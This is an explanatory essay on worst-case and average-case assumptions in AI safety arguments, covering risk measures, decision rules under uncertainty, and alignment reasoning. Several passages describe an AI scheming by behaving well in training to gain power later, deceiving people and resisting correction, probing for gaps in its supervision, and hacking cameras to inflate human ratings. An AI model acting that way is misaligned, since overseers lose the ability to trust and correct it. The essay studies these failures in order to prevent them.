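# Worst-case and average-case assumptions in safety guarantees for advanced AI

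## What is the difference between a worst-case and an average-case assumption?

Nobody can test an AI system under every condition it will meet, so any argument that it is safe has to assume something about those conditions. A *worst-case assumption* is that the most harmful possibility within a stated set occurs. An *average-case assumption* is that conditions come from a stated probability distribution, so safety is judged by expected harm. Both terms come from computer science, where they usually apply to a program's running time rather than to harm. The simplest form of the sorting method quicksort, for example, needs roughly n log n steps for a randomly ordered list of n items, but about n² for the worst orderings. Smoothed analysis, a later hybrid, averages over small random changes to the worst input.

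A *safety guarantee* is a bound on harm that follows from stated assumptions and holds only if they do. Developers can present one as part of a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for the most capable AI systems, traces the technique to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and repeats the standard definition, which requires the system to be safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". A safety case therefore has to name the conditions it covers. The phrase "worst-case AI safety" can also refer to a different subject, work on preventing the very worst outcomes, such as suffering on an astronomical scale, as in *An introduction to worst-case AI safety*.

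Most of the systems in question are *models*, programs that learn their behaviour from data. During *training*, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, so that its outputs on the training examples score better. People may later use the model in conditions that differ from those in which developers trained or tested it. This difference is called a *distribution shift*. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting failures, in which a model stops performing its function when it faces inputs, environments or tasks that it never encountered in training.

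### Four ways to measure harm

Here x is a condition the system may meet, such as a request to a chatbot, and h(x) is the harm that results, with zero meaning none. Calculating h(x) requires first deciding what counts as harm. Engineers call a precise statement of acceptable behaviour or effects a *specification*. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a research agenda from Singapore's AI safety institute, separates writing the specification from validation (checking whether it matches what users and society need) and verification (checking whether the finished system meets it). If the specification omits some kind of harm, h omits it too, and the system can look safe both on average and in the worst case.

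Now let D be a probability distribution over conditions. Four summaries of h come up again and again:

- The average, E_D[h(x)], weights the harm in each condition by the probability of that condition.
- The maximum, max h(x), is the largest harm over every x in a stated set. Probabilities play no part in it.
- The quantile, or *value at risk*, VaR_τ, is the smallest level t such that harm exceeds t with probability at most τ. With τ = 0.05 it marks the point where the worst 5% of cases begin.
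- The *conditional value at risk*, CVaR_τ, is the mean harm within the worst fraction τ of cases.

The quantile gives the start of the tail and no information about how bad things get beyond it. Conditional value at risk fills that gap by averaging the quantiles across the tail:

CVaR_τ = (1/τ) ∫₀^τ VaR_u du

As Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) explain in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, this one formula runs all the way from the average to the maximum. At τ = 1 the "tail" is the whole distribution and the result is the ordinary average. As τ shrinks towards zero the result approaches the maximum, or more exactly the largest harm to which D gives any probability. (Many authors label the measure by the complement, so that CVaR95 means the mean of the worst 5%.)

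### Two assistants

Suppose a company must choose between two assistants. Assistant A does harm of size 1 in 1% of requests. Assistant B does harm of size 10,000 in one request in ten million, and otherwise none.

| Measure | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Quantile at 5% | 0 | 0 |
| Mean of the worst 5% | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Mean of the worst 0.1% | 1 | 1 |
| Mean of the worst 0.01% | 1 | 10 |
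| Maximum | 1 | 10,000 |

B does a tenth as much harm as A on average, but ten thousand times as much in the worst case. The quantile at 5% is the same for both, because both do no harm in 95% of cases. The mean of the worst 5% favours B. For A, that tail contains the 1% of requests that go wrong and another 4% that do not, which gives a mean of 0.2. B comes out worse only when the tail is narrower than one request in a thousand. A tail measure therefore protects against rare disasters only if τ is small enough.

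(A common shortcut defines conditional value at risk as the mean of all harms at or above the quantile. In this example the quantile at 5% is zero, every request does harm of at least zero, and the shortcut just returns the plain average. *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) discusses this breakdown for outcomes that come in discrete lumps. The integral above avoids it.)

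If D is right and harms simply add up, the average is the correct basis for choosing, however many users there are. At a billion requests a day, A would do a total harm of 10 million and B would do 1 million. But at that scale B's worst case would become routine, with about a hundred failures a day.

These averages can be badly off if D is wrong. If an attacker or a distribution shift raises B's failure rate from one in ten million to one in a thousand, B's average becomes 10, a thousand times A's original average. The same attacker can do far less with A, whose average would be only 1 even if it failed on every request.

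This story is linked exactly to the tail measure, *conditional value at risk*. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) explains that this measure equals the highest average that can result when the probability of any outcome may rise by a factor of at most 1/τ. Choosing τ therefore means choosing how large a shift to prepare for. The attack on B multiplied the probability of failure by 10,000, so the relevant τ is 0.0001, and the table gives 10 for the mean of the worst 0.01%.

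*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports differences larger than a factor of 10,000 between phrasings of the same request. The researchers took harmful requests from a standard test set, had a language model paraphrase each one 25 times without any attempt at trickery, and estimated how often small open models would answer harmfully. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the model Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about one in a million of giving a harmful answer. With the paraphrase most likely to produce one, the estimated chance was 19%. This figure doesn't describe ordinary use, because it comes from the worst of 25 versions of an already harmful request, but it shows that trying a few paraphrases can be enough to turn a rare failure into a common one.

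The ranking of models can reverse too. Angell and colleagues also put 313 harmful requests to the models repeatedly. With few answers per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer of the requests than Qwen2.5-7B did. Past a thousand answers per request, the order reversed, and after ten thousand, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests, compared with 63.9% for Qwen.

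Evidence from larger models is more mixed. Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, gave 901 socially sensitive prompts to eleven language models and had three language models score the answers for harm. Gemini 1.5 Pro had a slightly higher mean score than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.463 against 0.449) but a lower mean over its worst 5% (3.50 against 3.78). Abhishek and colleagues conclude that averages hide the failures that matter most. Their results only weakly support this, since these are the only two models whose order differs between the two rankings. The average may be a fair guide to the worst 5%, but the worst 5% is about 45 prompts, and a failure like B's would almost certainly not be among them.

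### Worst over what?

The maximum in the table is over requests. One can also take a worst case over other things, so two people who both say "worst case" may be making quite different claims.

A chatbot's possible inputs are all the texts that fit into its prompt, far too many to check one by one. Language models normally choose their words partly at random and give almost any text some tiny probability, so the literal worst-case answer to any prompt is about as bad as text can be. A more useful measure is the probability of a harmful answer to the worst prompt, which is a maximum over inputs and an average over outputs.

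An environment is the setting in which a system acts, including the other systems in it. Singapore AISI gives the example of a self-driving car that has learned to drive safely among human drivers but may be unsafe among other self-driving cars, even if each car is good at the task its developers tested.

Many different sets of weights can score equally well on the same training examples. Bengio and colleagues define "goal misgeneralisation" as a system learning a goal that fits its training data but carries over wrongly to new data. A worst-case assumption about training is that, of all the models consistent with the training and test results, the developers have ended up with the most harmful one.

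*An adversary's strategies.* A process that searches for the inputs or actions that defeat a safeguard is a form of *adversarial selection*, and it makes rare failures likely. The adversary might be a criminal, a rival, or the AI system itself. The worst case depends heavily on what the adversary can do. If developers publish a model's weights, an attacker can retrain the model as well as choose the prompts. Singapore AISI says that a worst-case assessment of such a model has to cover malicious retraining, but that few developers carry out such an assessment and it remains unclear how to do one rigorously.

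*Hypotheses about the world.* These include hypotheses about D itself. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, survey a field that looks for the decision that does best under the worst distribution in an "ambiguity set", a family of distributions consistent with what the decision-maker knows. Within each distribution the harm is still an average. If the ambiguity set K contains the true distribution D, then

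E_D[h(x)] ≤ max over P in K of E_P[h(x)] ≤ max h(x)

*Kernel Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) states the second inequality, which makes this approach less cautious than planning for the single worst condition.

Löhr and colleagues argue that a tail measure alone does not cover this last kind of uncertainty. Conditional value at risk guards against reweightings of one estimated distribution. If that estimate gives some failure a probability of zero, the probability remains zero even when multiplied by 10,000. They propose using a set of plausible distributions, which is wide where the model has few similar examples to draw on and narrow where it has many, and planning for the worst distribution in the set. One setting controls how plausible a distribution must be to be included. The strictest setting leaves a single best estimate, while the loosest includes every distribution,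 so that only the worst outcome matters.

### Meeting a bound and optimising for the worst

Suppose that h(x) ≤ b for every x in the set. Then the average harm is at most b under *every* distribution over that set, because an average cannot exceed the largest value being averaged. The main attraction of worst-case bounds is that we can limit the average harm in this way without knowing D. A design that is acceptable in the worst case is therefore also acceptable on average, by the same standard of acceptable harm.

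A bound on the average guarantees much less. By Markov's inequality, an average of at most m limits the probability of harm of size c or more to m/c. With m = 0.001 and c = 10,000, the limit is one in ten million. B fails exactly that often, so a company that required an average of at most 0.001 would have approved B. The limit would also no longer apply once D changed.

The minimax rule selects the design with the smallest maximum harm (decision theorists who count gains instead of losses call it maximin). This differs from requiring a design to meet a bound, and it can select a design with high average harm. Suppose a third assistant, C, refuses every request, and each refusal does harm of size 0.5 to somebody who needed an answer. C's maximum harm is 0.5, the lowest of the three, so the minimax rule selects it. Its average harm is also 0.5, fifty times A's. That average is within C's worst-case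 bound, but the bound is a poor one.

Now suppose the company fixes a tolerable harm, b, in advance. With b = 1, A and C pass and B fails, so the company can choose A for its better average. With b = 0.1, all three fail, and the company learns that none of its designs has the guarantee it wanted. Minimax would have selected C in both cases, because an optimiser always returns the best available option, even when no option meets the bound.

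The same problem arises in engineering. *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) warns that a strategy hedged against a rare worst case can be suboptimal in most cases. In machine learning, *Generalization Bounds with Minimal Dependency on Hypothesis Class via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) cites experiments in which robust training lowered average performance. It also cites an exception in which robust training helped because there were very few training examples.

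If some condition causes harm of 100 whatever anybody builds, every design has a worst-case harm of at least 100, so comparing worst cases may not show which design is better. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* (2025) instead compares each design with the best one available under each candidate distribution and minimises the largest shortfall, or *regret*. This excludes harm that no design could have avoided.

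## What reasons are there to assume that things go as badly as possible?

Requiring a worst-case bound can rule out useful designs, so a developer needs a reason to do it. Paul Christiano, who works on AI *alignment* (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), argued in 2018 that a powerful system that fails catastrophically may do irreversible damage before anybody can step in. An average-case guarantee on the training data doesn't rule this out, because the system may still fail with small probability under familiar conditions, or it may fail after a distribution shift. Christiano concluded that developers have to make sure their systems "never fail too badly" in either case.

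Irreversibility matters because people use these systems so often. If each use has an independent probability q of causing a catastrophe, the probability of at least one catastrophe in n uses is 1 − (1 − q)^n, or roughly 1 − e^(−qn). At the scale considered earlier, Assistant B would almost certainly fail on its first day, and if that failure were irreversible, nobody could learn from it. Keeping the total risk below 1% over a trillion requests would require q to be about one in a hundred trillion. An average could reflect this danger if it used the true distribution and counted the full harm of the catastrophe, but averages over training data usually do neither.

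### Malign and benign failures

No system copes with every possible input, so Christiano narrowed the demand for good worst-case behaviour by separating two kinds of failure. In a *benign failure*, a system meets a situation it can't handle and performs poorly. It may behave erratically or do what an attacker wants, much as insecure software does. In a *malign failure*, it stays competent but pursues an unintended goal. Benign failures can still be disastrous when the stakes are high, as human incompetence can, but Christiano thought it neither necessary nor possible to eliminate them in the worst case. He thought malign failures were less likely and might be avoidable even in the worst case.

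Part of his reason was that a malign failure takes skill. Training builds skill only in the parts of a model that do something on the training examples, so whatever produces the failure should already be running during training, when researchers could look for it.

The two kinds can be hard to separate. Suppose a system predicts what a person wants and then searches for the plan that best satisfies the prediction. If the prediction is slightly wrong, this ordinary mistake directs a capable search toward the wrong goal. Christiano hoped that the distinction would be clearer in systems that accept correction, though he called this hope highly speculative.

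Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured a similar distinction in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They put each question to a model at least 30 times and split its errors into *bias*, which repeats from one attempt to the next, and *variance*, which doesn't. On science questions, programming tasks and safety questionnaires, the models behaved less consistently the longer they reasoned or the more actions they took. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest, though the second trend was noisier. Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

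This makes malign failure look less typical, but Christiano's argument is about rare failures, and a share of all errors is weak evidence about those. The measure also separates malign from benign failures only loosely, since a model that gives the same wrong answer to a physics question every time has high bias but no hidden goal. The models tested, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, are much less capable than those of late 2026.

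### When something is searching for the failure

Christiano's argument starts from how much is at stake. Buck Shlegeris's *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021) distinguishes six other reasons for assuming the worst. Shlegeris, who works at the safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks people often conflate them. Each reason supports a different conclusion, so the objection that a scenario is far-fetched needs a different answer for each.

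Sometimes a capable opponent is looking for the failure. Shlegeris imagines ten clever people checking the actions that a misaligned AI proposes. The AI would probably come up with something harmful that they miss. Only a tiny share of possible actions are that harmful, but that doesn't make the AI unlikely to propose one, because it doesn't choose at random.

Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a numerical example of the same point in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has about 10^2,400 possible inputs. Suppose that 10^100 of them make it misbehave. Testing a billion random inputs a second would not find one of these before the end of the universe, but an adversary who understands the program may be able to.

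A search can find rare extremes without being hostile. Scott Garrabrant's *Optimization Amplifies* (2018) uses the example of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A single draw has about a 3 in 100,000 chance of exceeding 4, but the largest of a million draws almost certainly will. (Garrabrant gives 0.006% for a single draw, which is the chance of it being above 4 or below −4.)

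Strong selection also magnifies small errors in the target. Among a great many numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1, the one furthest from 0.499 will almost certainly be close to 1, and the one furthest from 0.501 will almost certainly be close to 0. With only ten numbers, either target gives a result near 0 about as often as one near 1. The same thing can happen when a system searches for plans using a slightly wrong prediction of what people want.

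Shlegeris would therefore concede to a sceptic that the harmful action is strange, but add that a powerful process is selecting for actions like it. The sceptic then has to show that no such selection is happening, that harmful actions don't exist, or that they are too hard for the adversary to find.

### Security mindset

Yudkowsky's dialogue describes two ways of defending against such a search. *Ordinary paranoia* means imagining attacks and blocking each one. *Security mindset*, a term he takes from the security expert Bruce Schneier, also involves guarding against mistakes in one's own assumptions and removing those assumptions where possible.

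His main example is a file of passwords. A designer who fears theft might encrypt the file and hide the key, then encrypt that key too, and so on up to seven keys. But an attacker who finds a way to read the disk directly would probably get all the keys, so the layers don't fail independently. A better design stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled value that lets the computer check a password without storing it. The case for its security then doesn't depend on keeping the file secret.

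Yudkowsky applies this to an AI that might improve itself overnight. When someone told him that dangerously fast improvement was unlikely, he replied that the design shouldn't depend on the speed. It should include a mechanism that measures the improvement and, past a set amount, suspends the system until a programmer approves. The worst-case assumption covers only the speed of improvement, and the builder no longer has to settle how fast that will be. Yudkowsky admits that the suspension mechanism could still fail for some other reason.

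A reader of Yudkowsky's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017) who had worked in fraud prevention asked whether lax security is often reasonable. Banks lose some money to fraud every year, reimburse their customers and spend much less on prevention than security experts would like. This is a good argument when losses are limited and repairable, but not when harm is irreversible. Yudkowsky's fictional expert likewise concedes that lax security can be reasonable for software that can't destroy anything important.

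### When most of the possibilities are bad

Shlegeris gives another reason, which applies even without an opponent. *Gradient descent*, the standard training algorithm, doesn't search for dangerous models specifically, but if most of the models it could find are dangerous, it will probably produce a dangerous one.

Shlegeris confused this situation with the previous one until days before he published. The difference is easy to calculate. If a share q of the options leads to disaster, a neutral process that picks one option causes disaster with probability q. A process that can try k options at random and use any harmful one it finds causes disaster with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k.

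| Share of bad options | One neutral pick | Search through 10,000 options |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 99.995% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.05% | 99.3% |

Removing half of the bad options halves the risk from a neutral pick but barely affects a search for a bad one. An intelligent search would need far fewer attempts. The risk from a misaligned AI looking for gaps in its supervision therefore depends on whether any gap is within its reach, while the risk from gradient descent depends on how common bad models are. Shlegeris writes that if half of the models gradient descent might find were aligned, humanity would have a 50% chance of surviving.

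Some researchers have tried to determine how common bad models are by counting the possible kinds of models. Their main concern is *scheming*, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can gain power later. A schemer could have almost any ultimate goal, while a model that isn't scheming must have motives from a much narrower range. These researchers conclude that training will probably produce a schemer because there are more possible schemers.

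Gradient descent does not select for or against danger itself, but it selects strongly for high scores, so simply counting the possible models of each kind can mislead. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) warns that counting arguments often neglect how much selection acts on the things being counted. If training favours one class of models, it is unclear why the number of models in each class should matter. Carlsmith relies instead on a "hazy counting argument", which he calls "unprincipled and informal". It holds that the variety of possible schemers gives some reason to take scheming seriously, but it does not fix a probability.

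Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope's *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) argues that counting alone gives no reason to expect a bad outcome, because the same reasoning would predict that trained networks fail on new examples. Of the functions that fit a finite training set, far more are wrong on new examples than right. Yet trained networks often do well on them.

A similar dispute arose in an online discussion of Christiano's work. One participant remarked that most possible bridge designs would fall down, yet anyone betting that newly finished bridges will stand would almost always win. Another replied that this depends on somebody knowing how to design a bridge that stands, and that nobody yet knows the equivalent for advanced AI. I don't see how counting designs could settle this, because the answer depends on which designs engineers and training algorithms select.

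When a critic calls the scenario far-fetched, anyone who relies on this reason has to argue that the scenario is likely and defend their view of the distribution, because they can't point to an adversary.

### Solving the hardest version

Cryptographers who design a private messaging system assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, even though they know this is usually false. A method that works against a constant eavesdropper also works against an occasional one, but the reverse doesn't hold. Shlegeris gives an example from alignment, where researchers developing one training method assume they have no tools for understanding a model's internals, because they want an alternative in case such tools fail.

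Someone can think the worst case is unlikely and still want to solve it, because a solution should work however the facts turn out. This reason for assuming the worst fails if the pessimistic assumption makes the problem insoluble, which the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt expects of most such assumptions.

Christiano turned this attitude into a research method, which he described in 2021. He wants to rule out *egregious misalignment*, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists correction. He proposes a training method on paper, then looks for a plausible story of how it could end that way. Once he finds one, he drops or changes the proposal, even if the story is improbable. He also rejects methods that couldn't compete with ordinary AI.

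In one such proposal, developers train an AI to predict what cameras will show if it follows a given plan, and people rate the predicted videos. In the failure story, the AI understands the world better than the raters and finds a plan that hacks the cameras, so that the video looks better than any real outcome would. Christiano thought this was likely to happen eventually but far from certain, and he considered that enough to rule the proposal out.

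A later proposal was to search for predictive models that people could understand. Christiano imagined it failing with an AI that simulated the world atom by atom, then noticed that this story was inconsistent because the simulation would have to include the AI's own computer. But he could still imagine the proposal failing with a less detailed model that was alien to human thinking.

Christiano argues that assuming the worst can be faster than studying typical behaviour, because it is often easier to think of one failure than to work out what an algorithm will do in practice. It also doesn't require knowing what future AI will look like. He put the chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story at 25–50%.

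Much depends on which stories of failure count as plausible. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected that one can always say that nobody fully controls what a model learns, so it might do something terrible in a new situation. Christiano answered that a story must also include how the model thinks and why that leads to disaster. He adds detail until the story contradicts itself or he has to admit that it seems plausible enough. Shah replied that this takes a lot of intuition and he couldn't do it himself.

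Even if researchers run out of failure stories, there may be one that nobody has thought of. Christiano doesn't expect a literal proof of safety, and he expects experiments to reveal failures that researchers missed on paper. He thinks that after a long unsuccessful search for failure stories, researchers can go further and try to write the kind of argument Yudkowsky wants, explaining why there can't be any.

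### Where effort makes the most difference

A researcher might also study bad scenarios because work on them does the most good. Let x be the amount of progress on alignment, d the difficulty of the problem and p the probability of success. Shlegeris supposes that p follows a logistic curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(x − d)))

Differentiating with respect to x gives

dp/dx = e^(−(x − d)) / (1 + e^(−(x − d)))² = p(1 − p)

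The gain from a little extra progress is therefore about 25 times as large when the outcome is evenly balanced (0.25 at p = 0.5) as when it is nearly settled (about 0.01 at p = 0.01 or p = 0.99).

In an example from Yudkowsky, a fictional expert considers a hopelessly insecure project whose odds of failure are 1,000,000 to 1. Good advice might improve those odds fivefold, to 200,000 to 1, raising the chance of success from about 0.0001% to 0.0005%. The same improvement would raise a 15% chance of success to about 47%.

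This argument favours working on situations where the chance of catastrophe is near 50%, rather than on the worst case. People who put the chance well below 50% should work on situations that are worse than they expect, and can use this argument to answer anyone who calls those situations far-fetched. People who put it well above 50% should work on situations that are better than they expect.

Steinhardt pointed out that the argument doesn't single out 50% either, because the gain per hour of work is p(1 − p) multiplied by the progress that an hour produces. In a situation with a 10% chance of catastrophe, p(1 − p) is 0.09, compared with 0.25 at 50%, so the 10% situation is the better choice if an hour there produces more than about 2.8 times as much progress. Steinhardt thinks the problem is plausibly more tractable in such situations. Neglect can also change the choice. If everybody is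 working on the 50% cases and nobody on the 90% cases, a newcomer should probably choose the 90% cases. Many ideas, skills and organisations are also useful in more than one situation.

The gain also has to be weighted by the probability that the situation is real. In his sequel, Yudkowsky warns against the temptation to assume whatever would make success possible when it looks unlikely, because each added assumption makes it less likely that all of them are true. Three independent assumptions with a 20% chance each are all true less than 1% of the time.

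### Many small risks and a habit of optimism

Sometimes a good outcome requires many separate things to go right. Shlegeris doesn't think it very likely that a terrorist will join the people who label an AI's training data and poison the data. But he thinks there are probably 100 scenarios about as plausible. If each had an independent 1% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be 63%. At 0.1% each, it would be about 10%. Shared causes would change these totals. Because preventing a single scenario achieves little, the argument supports easy precautions against many failures more than a burdensome one against any single failure. On this view, a particular failure can be worth preventing even though it probably won't happen.

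MIRI's dialogue describes a real case in which companies sent automated emails from made-up addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they didn't control. Somebody registered it and began to receive the replies and bounced messages, some of which contained bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. The senders could have foreseen this particular danger, but using an address they controlled would have prevented it even if they hadn't.

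The last reason on Shlegeris's list, which he credits to Ryan Greenblatt, is the *planning fallacy*, people's tendency to be too optimistic about their plans. It justifies making forecasts more pessimistic, but not as pessimistic as possible. Shlegeris doesn't reply to the sceptic on this point, but the natural reply is to show how often comparable plans have gone worse than the planners expected.

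### Expecting the worst and choosing to work on it

Mary Phuong, who gave Shlegeris suggestions on the post, proposed separating the question of when to believe that things will go badly from the question of when to focus on the cases in which they do. An adversary, a mostly bad set of outcomes and the planning fallacy bear on the first question, while the cryptographers' approach and the argument about effort bear on the second. A long list of small risks bears on both, because some failure may be likely even if each one is unlikely.

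Different evidence counts against each kind of reason. Evidence that a model isn't looking for gaps in its supervision weakens the reason to believe that it will find one. But showing that eavesdropping is rare doesn't weaken the case for designing encryption to withstand it. A critic would have to show that the problem can't be solved when eavesdropping is assumed, or that the effort of solving it would do more good elsewhere.

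## How should one decide when nobody knows the probability of failure?

Several of the reasons above depend on a probability, such as how common dangerous models are among those that training might produce. For many failures of advanced AI, nobody has a figure that others would accept. The economist Frank Knight distinguished this situation from ordinary risk in 1921, and *Knightian uncertainty* now means uncertainty that no single probability distribution can express. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2024) borrows an example from the social theorist Jon Elster. A political scientist could be pressed to name a probability that Norway will be a democracy in 3000, but hardly anybody would act on the number. Sunstein adds an intermediate case, *bounded uncertainty*, in which people know only that a probability lies between, say, 1% and 5%.

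Decision theorists have several rules for choosing under such conditions, and the rules disagree.

### One decision under five rules

Suppose a developer can deploy a new AI system now, deploy it with restrictions, or wait. The system may be safe, faulty in ways that the restrictions would contain, or malign, meaning that it competently pursues a goal nobody intended. If it is malign, the restrictions would reduce the damage but not prevent it. The invented figures below are benefits minus harms, with waiting set at zero.

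| | Safe | Faulty | Malign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 100 | −20 | −200 |
| Deploy with restrictions | 70 | 50 | −50 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Expected utility* multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds the results. If the probabilities of safe, faulty and malign are 90%, 9% and 1%, deploying now scores 86.2 and restricted deployment scores 67, so the developer should deploy now. If they are 30%, 10% and 60%, both scores are negative (−92 and −4), so the developer should wait.

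A developer with no idea of the probabilities could treat all three states as equally likely, which is the *principle of insufficient reason*. Restricted deployment then has the highest expected value, 23.3. Sunstein calls the principle arbitrary, because ignorance is no better a reason for equal probabilities than for unequal ones. The result also depends on how the developer divides up the possibilities. If the developer lists three ways of being malign instead of one, each of the five states has probability one fifth, the expected value of restricted deployment falls to −6, and waiting becomes the best option.

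*Maximin* selects the option whose worst outcome is best. It is the minimax rule stated in terms of gains instead of harms. Here the worst outcomes are −200, −50 and 0, so maximin selects waiting.

*Minimax regret* compares each outcome with the best the developer could have achieved in the same state. If the system is safe, waiting forgoes 100, so its regret is 100. *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice* (2023) traces the approach to the statisticians Abraham Wald (1950) and Leonard Savage (1951).

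| Regret | Safe | Faulty | Malign | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 0 | 70 | 200 | 200 |
| Deploy with restrictions | 30 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Wait | 100 | 50 | 0 | 100 |

Restricted deployment has the smallest maximum regret, so the rule selects it.

Unlike maximin, regret counts forgone benefits. It also avoids a strange consequence of maximin. *Learning Against Nature* (2026) points out that someone who assumes the worst about data of unknown quality will treat the data as worthless and ignore them. A developer who reasoned this way about safety tests would learn nothing from the results.

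But minimax regret also behaves oddly, because adding an option that it rejects can change which of the other options it selects. Suppose the developer could also spend the money on defences against malign systems, with payoffs of −50, −50 and 60. The largest regret of this new option is 150, so the rule doesn't select it. Adding it still raises the regret of restricted deployment in the malign state from 50 to 110. The largest regret from waiting stays at 100, so the rule now selects waiting.

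The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise in 1951. The *Hurwicz rule* scores each option by α × (best outcome) + (1 − α) × (worst outcome). The developer must choose α, from 0 for complete pessimism to 1 for complete optimism, and the rule gives no guidance on how to do so. Here the scores are 300α − 200 for deploying now, 120α − 50 for restricted deployment and 0 for waiting. Waiting scores highest when α is below about 0.42, immediate deployment when α is above about 0.83, and restricted deployment in between.

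### A set of probabilities instead of one

The rule with most influence on later work lets people use whatever they do know about probabilities. Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin expected utility* (1989), represent a person's uncertainty by a set C of probability distributions, and score each option f by its expected utility under the least favourable one:

J(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)]

This is distributionally robust optimisation with C as the "ambiguity set". It reduces to expected utility when C contains a single distribution and to maximin when C contains every distribution.

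Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the formula from conditions on a person's preferences. The most distinctive is *uncertainty aversion*: if someone is indifferent between two options, they like a random mixture of the two at least as much. For example, someone might be offered a prize for guessing the colour of the next ball drawn from an urn of red and black balls in unknown proportions. A bet on either colour might have almost no chance of winning. Tossing a fair coin to choose the colour gives a 50% chance whatever the urn contains, and many people would prefer that.

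Now suppose the developer believes that the probability of "faulty" is 20% and that the probability of "malign", p, is between 1% and 30%. The expected utility is 76 − 300p for deploying now and 66 − 120p for restricted deployment. Both are lowest at p = 0.3, where they equal −14 and 30, so the rule selects restricted deployment.

*Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a choice "objectively rational" if its expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's under every distribution in the set, and "subjectively rational" if its lowest expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's lowest. Restricted deployment beats waiting under every p up to 30%, so anyone who accepts the set should prefer it to waiting. It beats immediate deployment only when p is above about 5.6%, so two people who accept the same set can still reasonably disagree about whether to impose the restrictions.

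The upper limit on p decides the outcome. With a limit below 5.6%, the rule selects immediate deployment. With one above 55%, it selects waiting. The theorem doesn't help to set the limit, because it infers C from the preferences a person already has. (Some researchers have proposed AI agents that would themselves act on the most pessimistic belief in such a set.)

### When Rawls thought maximin reasonable

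The best-known defence of maximin comes from political philosophy. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing what place they would have in it. He argued that they should choose by maximin, though he denied that it was a good general rule for uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* lists three conditions that make it reasonable:

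- There is little or no basis for estimating probabilities.
- The outcome that maximin guarantees is acceptable, and the chooser cares relatively little about gaining more.
- The other options have outcomes that the chooser could not accept.

Rawls also stressed that his imagined choice is grave and that nobody can repeat or reverse it, which recalls Christiano's argument about irreversible failure.

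One of Rawls's own examples shows how badly maximin can do without these conditions. One lottery pays either 0 or n, and another pays either 1/n or 1. With n = 1,000, maximin selects the lottery that pays 0.001 or 1 over the one that pays 0 or 1,000, which is absurd. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that you would be right to take the second lottery if you needed 1/n to stay alive.

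Rawls later said that his argument relied mainly on the other two conditions and only slightly on ignorance of the probabilities. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) likewise bases worst-case reasoning on aversion to risk rather than to unknown probabilities. On that view, there would be a case for giving an AI catastrophe extra weight even if its probability were known.

### Harsanyi's flight to Chicago

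In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, the economist John Harsanyi (1975) argues that maximin is irrational, using the example of a New Yorker with two job offers. One is a tedious, badly paid job in New York. The other is an excellent job in Chicago, but taking it requires a flight, and the plane might crash. Maximin selects the New York job, however unlikely the crash and however much better the Chicago job, and the same reasoning implies that nobody should ever cross a street.

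Harsanyi's underlying objection is that maximin lets one possible disaster determine the choice, however improbable it is. The same problem arises in the deployment table, where waiting remains the maximin choice even if the probability of a malign system is one in a trillion and a safe system is worth a million instead of 100.

Defenders of Rawls can answer that his conditions exclude these cases. The traveller can estimate the danger from airline accident statistics and cares a great deal about the better job, so only the condition about unacceptable outcomes holds.

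I think this rescues Rawls from the example, but Harsanyi had a further argument that it doesn't touch. He granted that maximin sometimes gives sensible advice, and claimed that it does so only when expected utility gives nearly the same advice. A short calculation supports him. Suppose the cautious option yields 0 and the risky one yields a gain g, or a loss L with probability p. Expected utility favours caution when

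p > g / (g + L)

If the gain g from taking a risk is 1 and the loss L from disaster is 999,999, caution has the higher expected value whenever the probability of disaster, p, is above one in a million. Rawls's conditions describe this kind of case, with little to gain and a great deal to lose. When they hold, one can choose without estimating p, but only because almost any estimate would lead to the same choice.

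That is still useful when nobody can agree on p. Sunstein recommends a similar *breakeven analysis* for regulators, who can sometimes see that a rule is worthwhile across the range of possible benefits.

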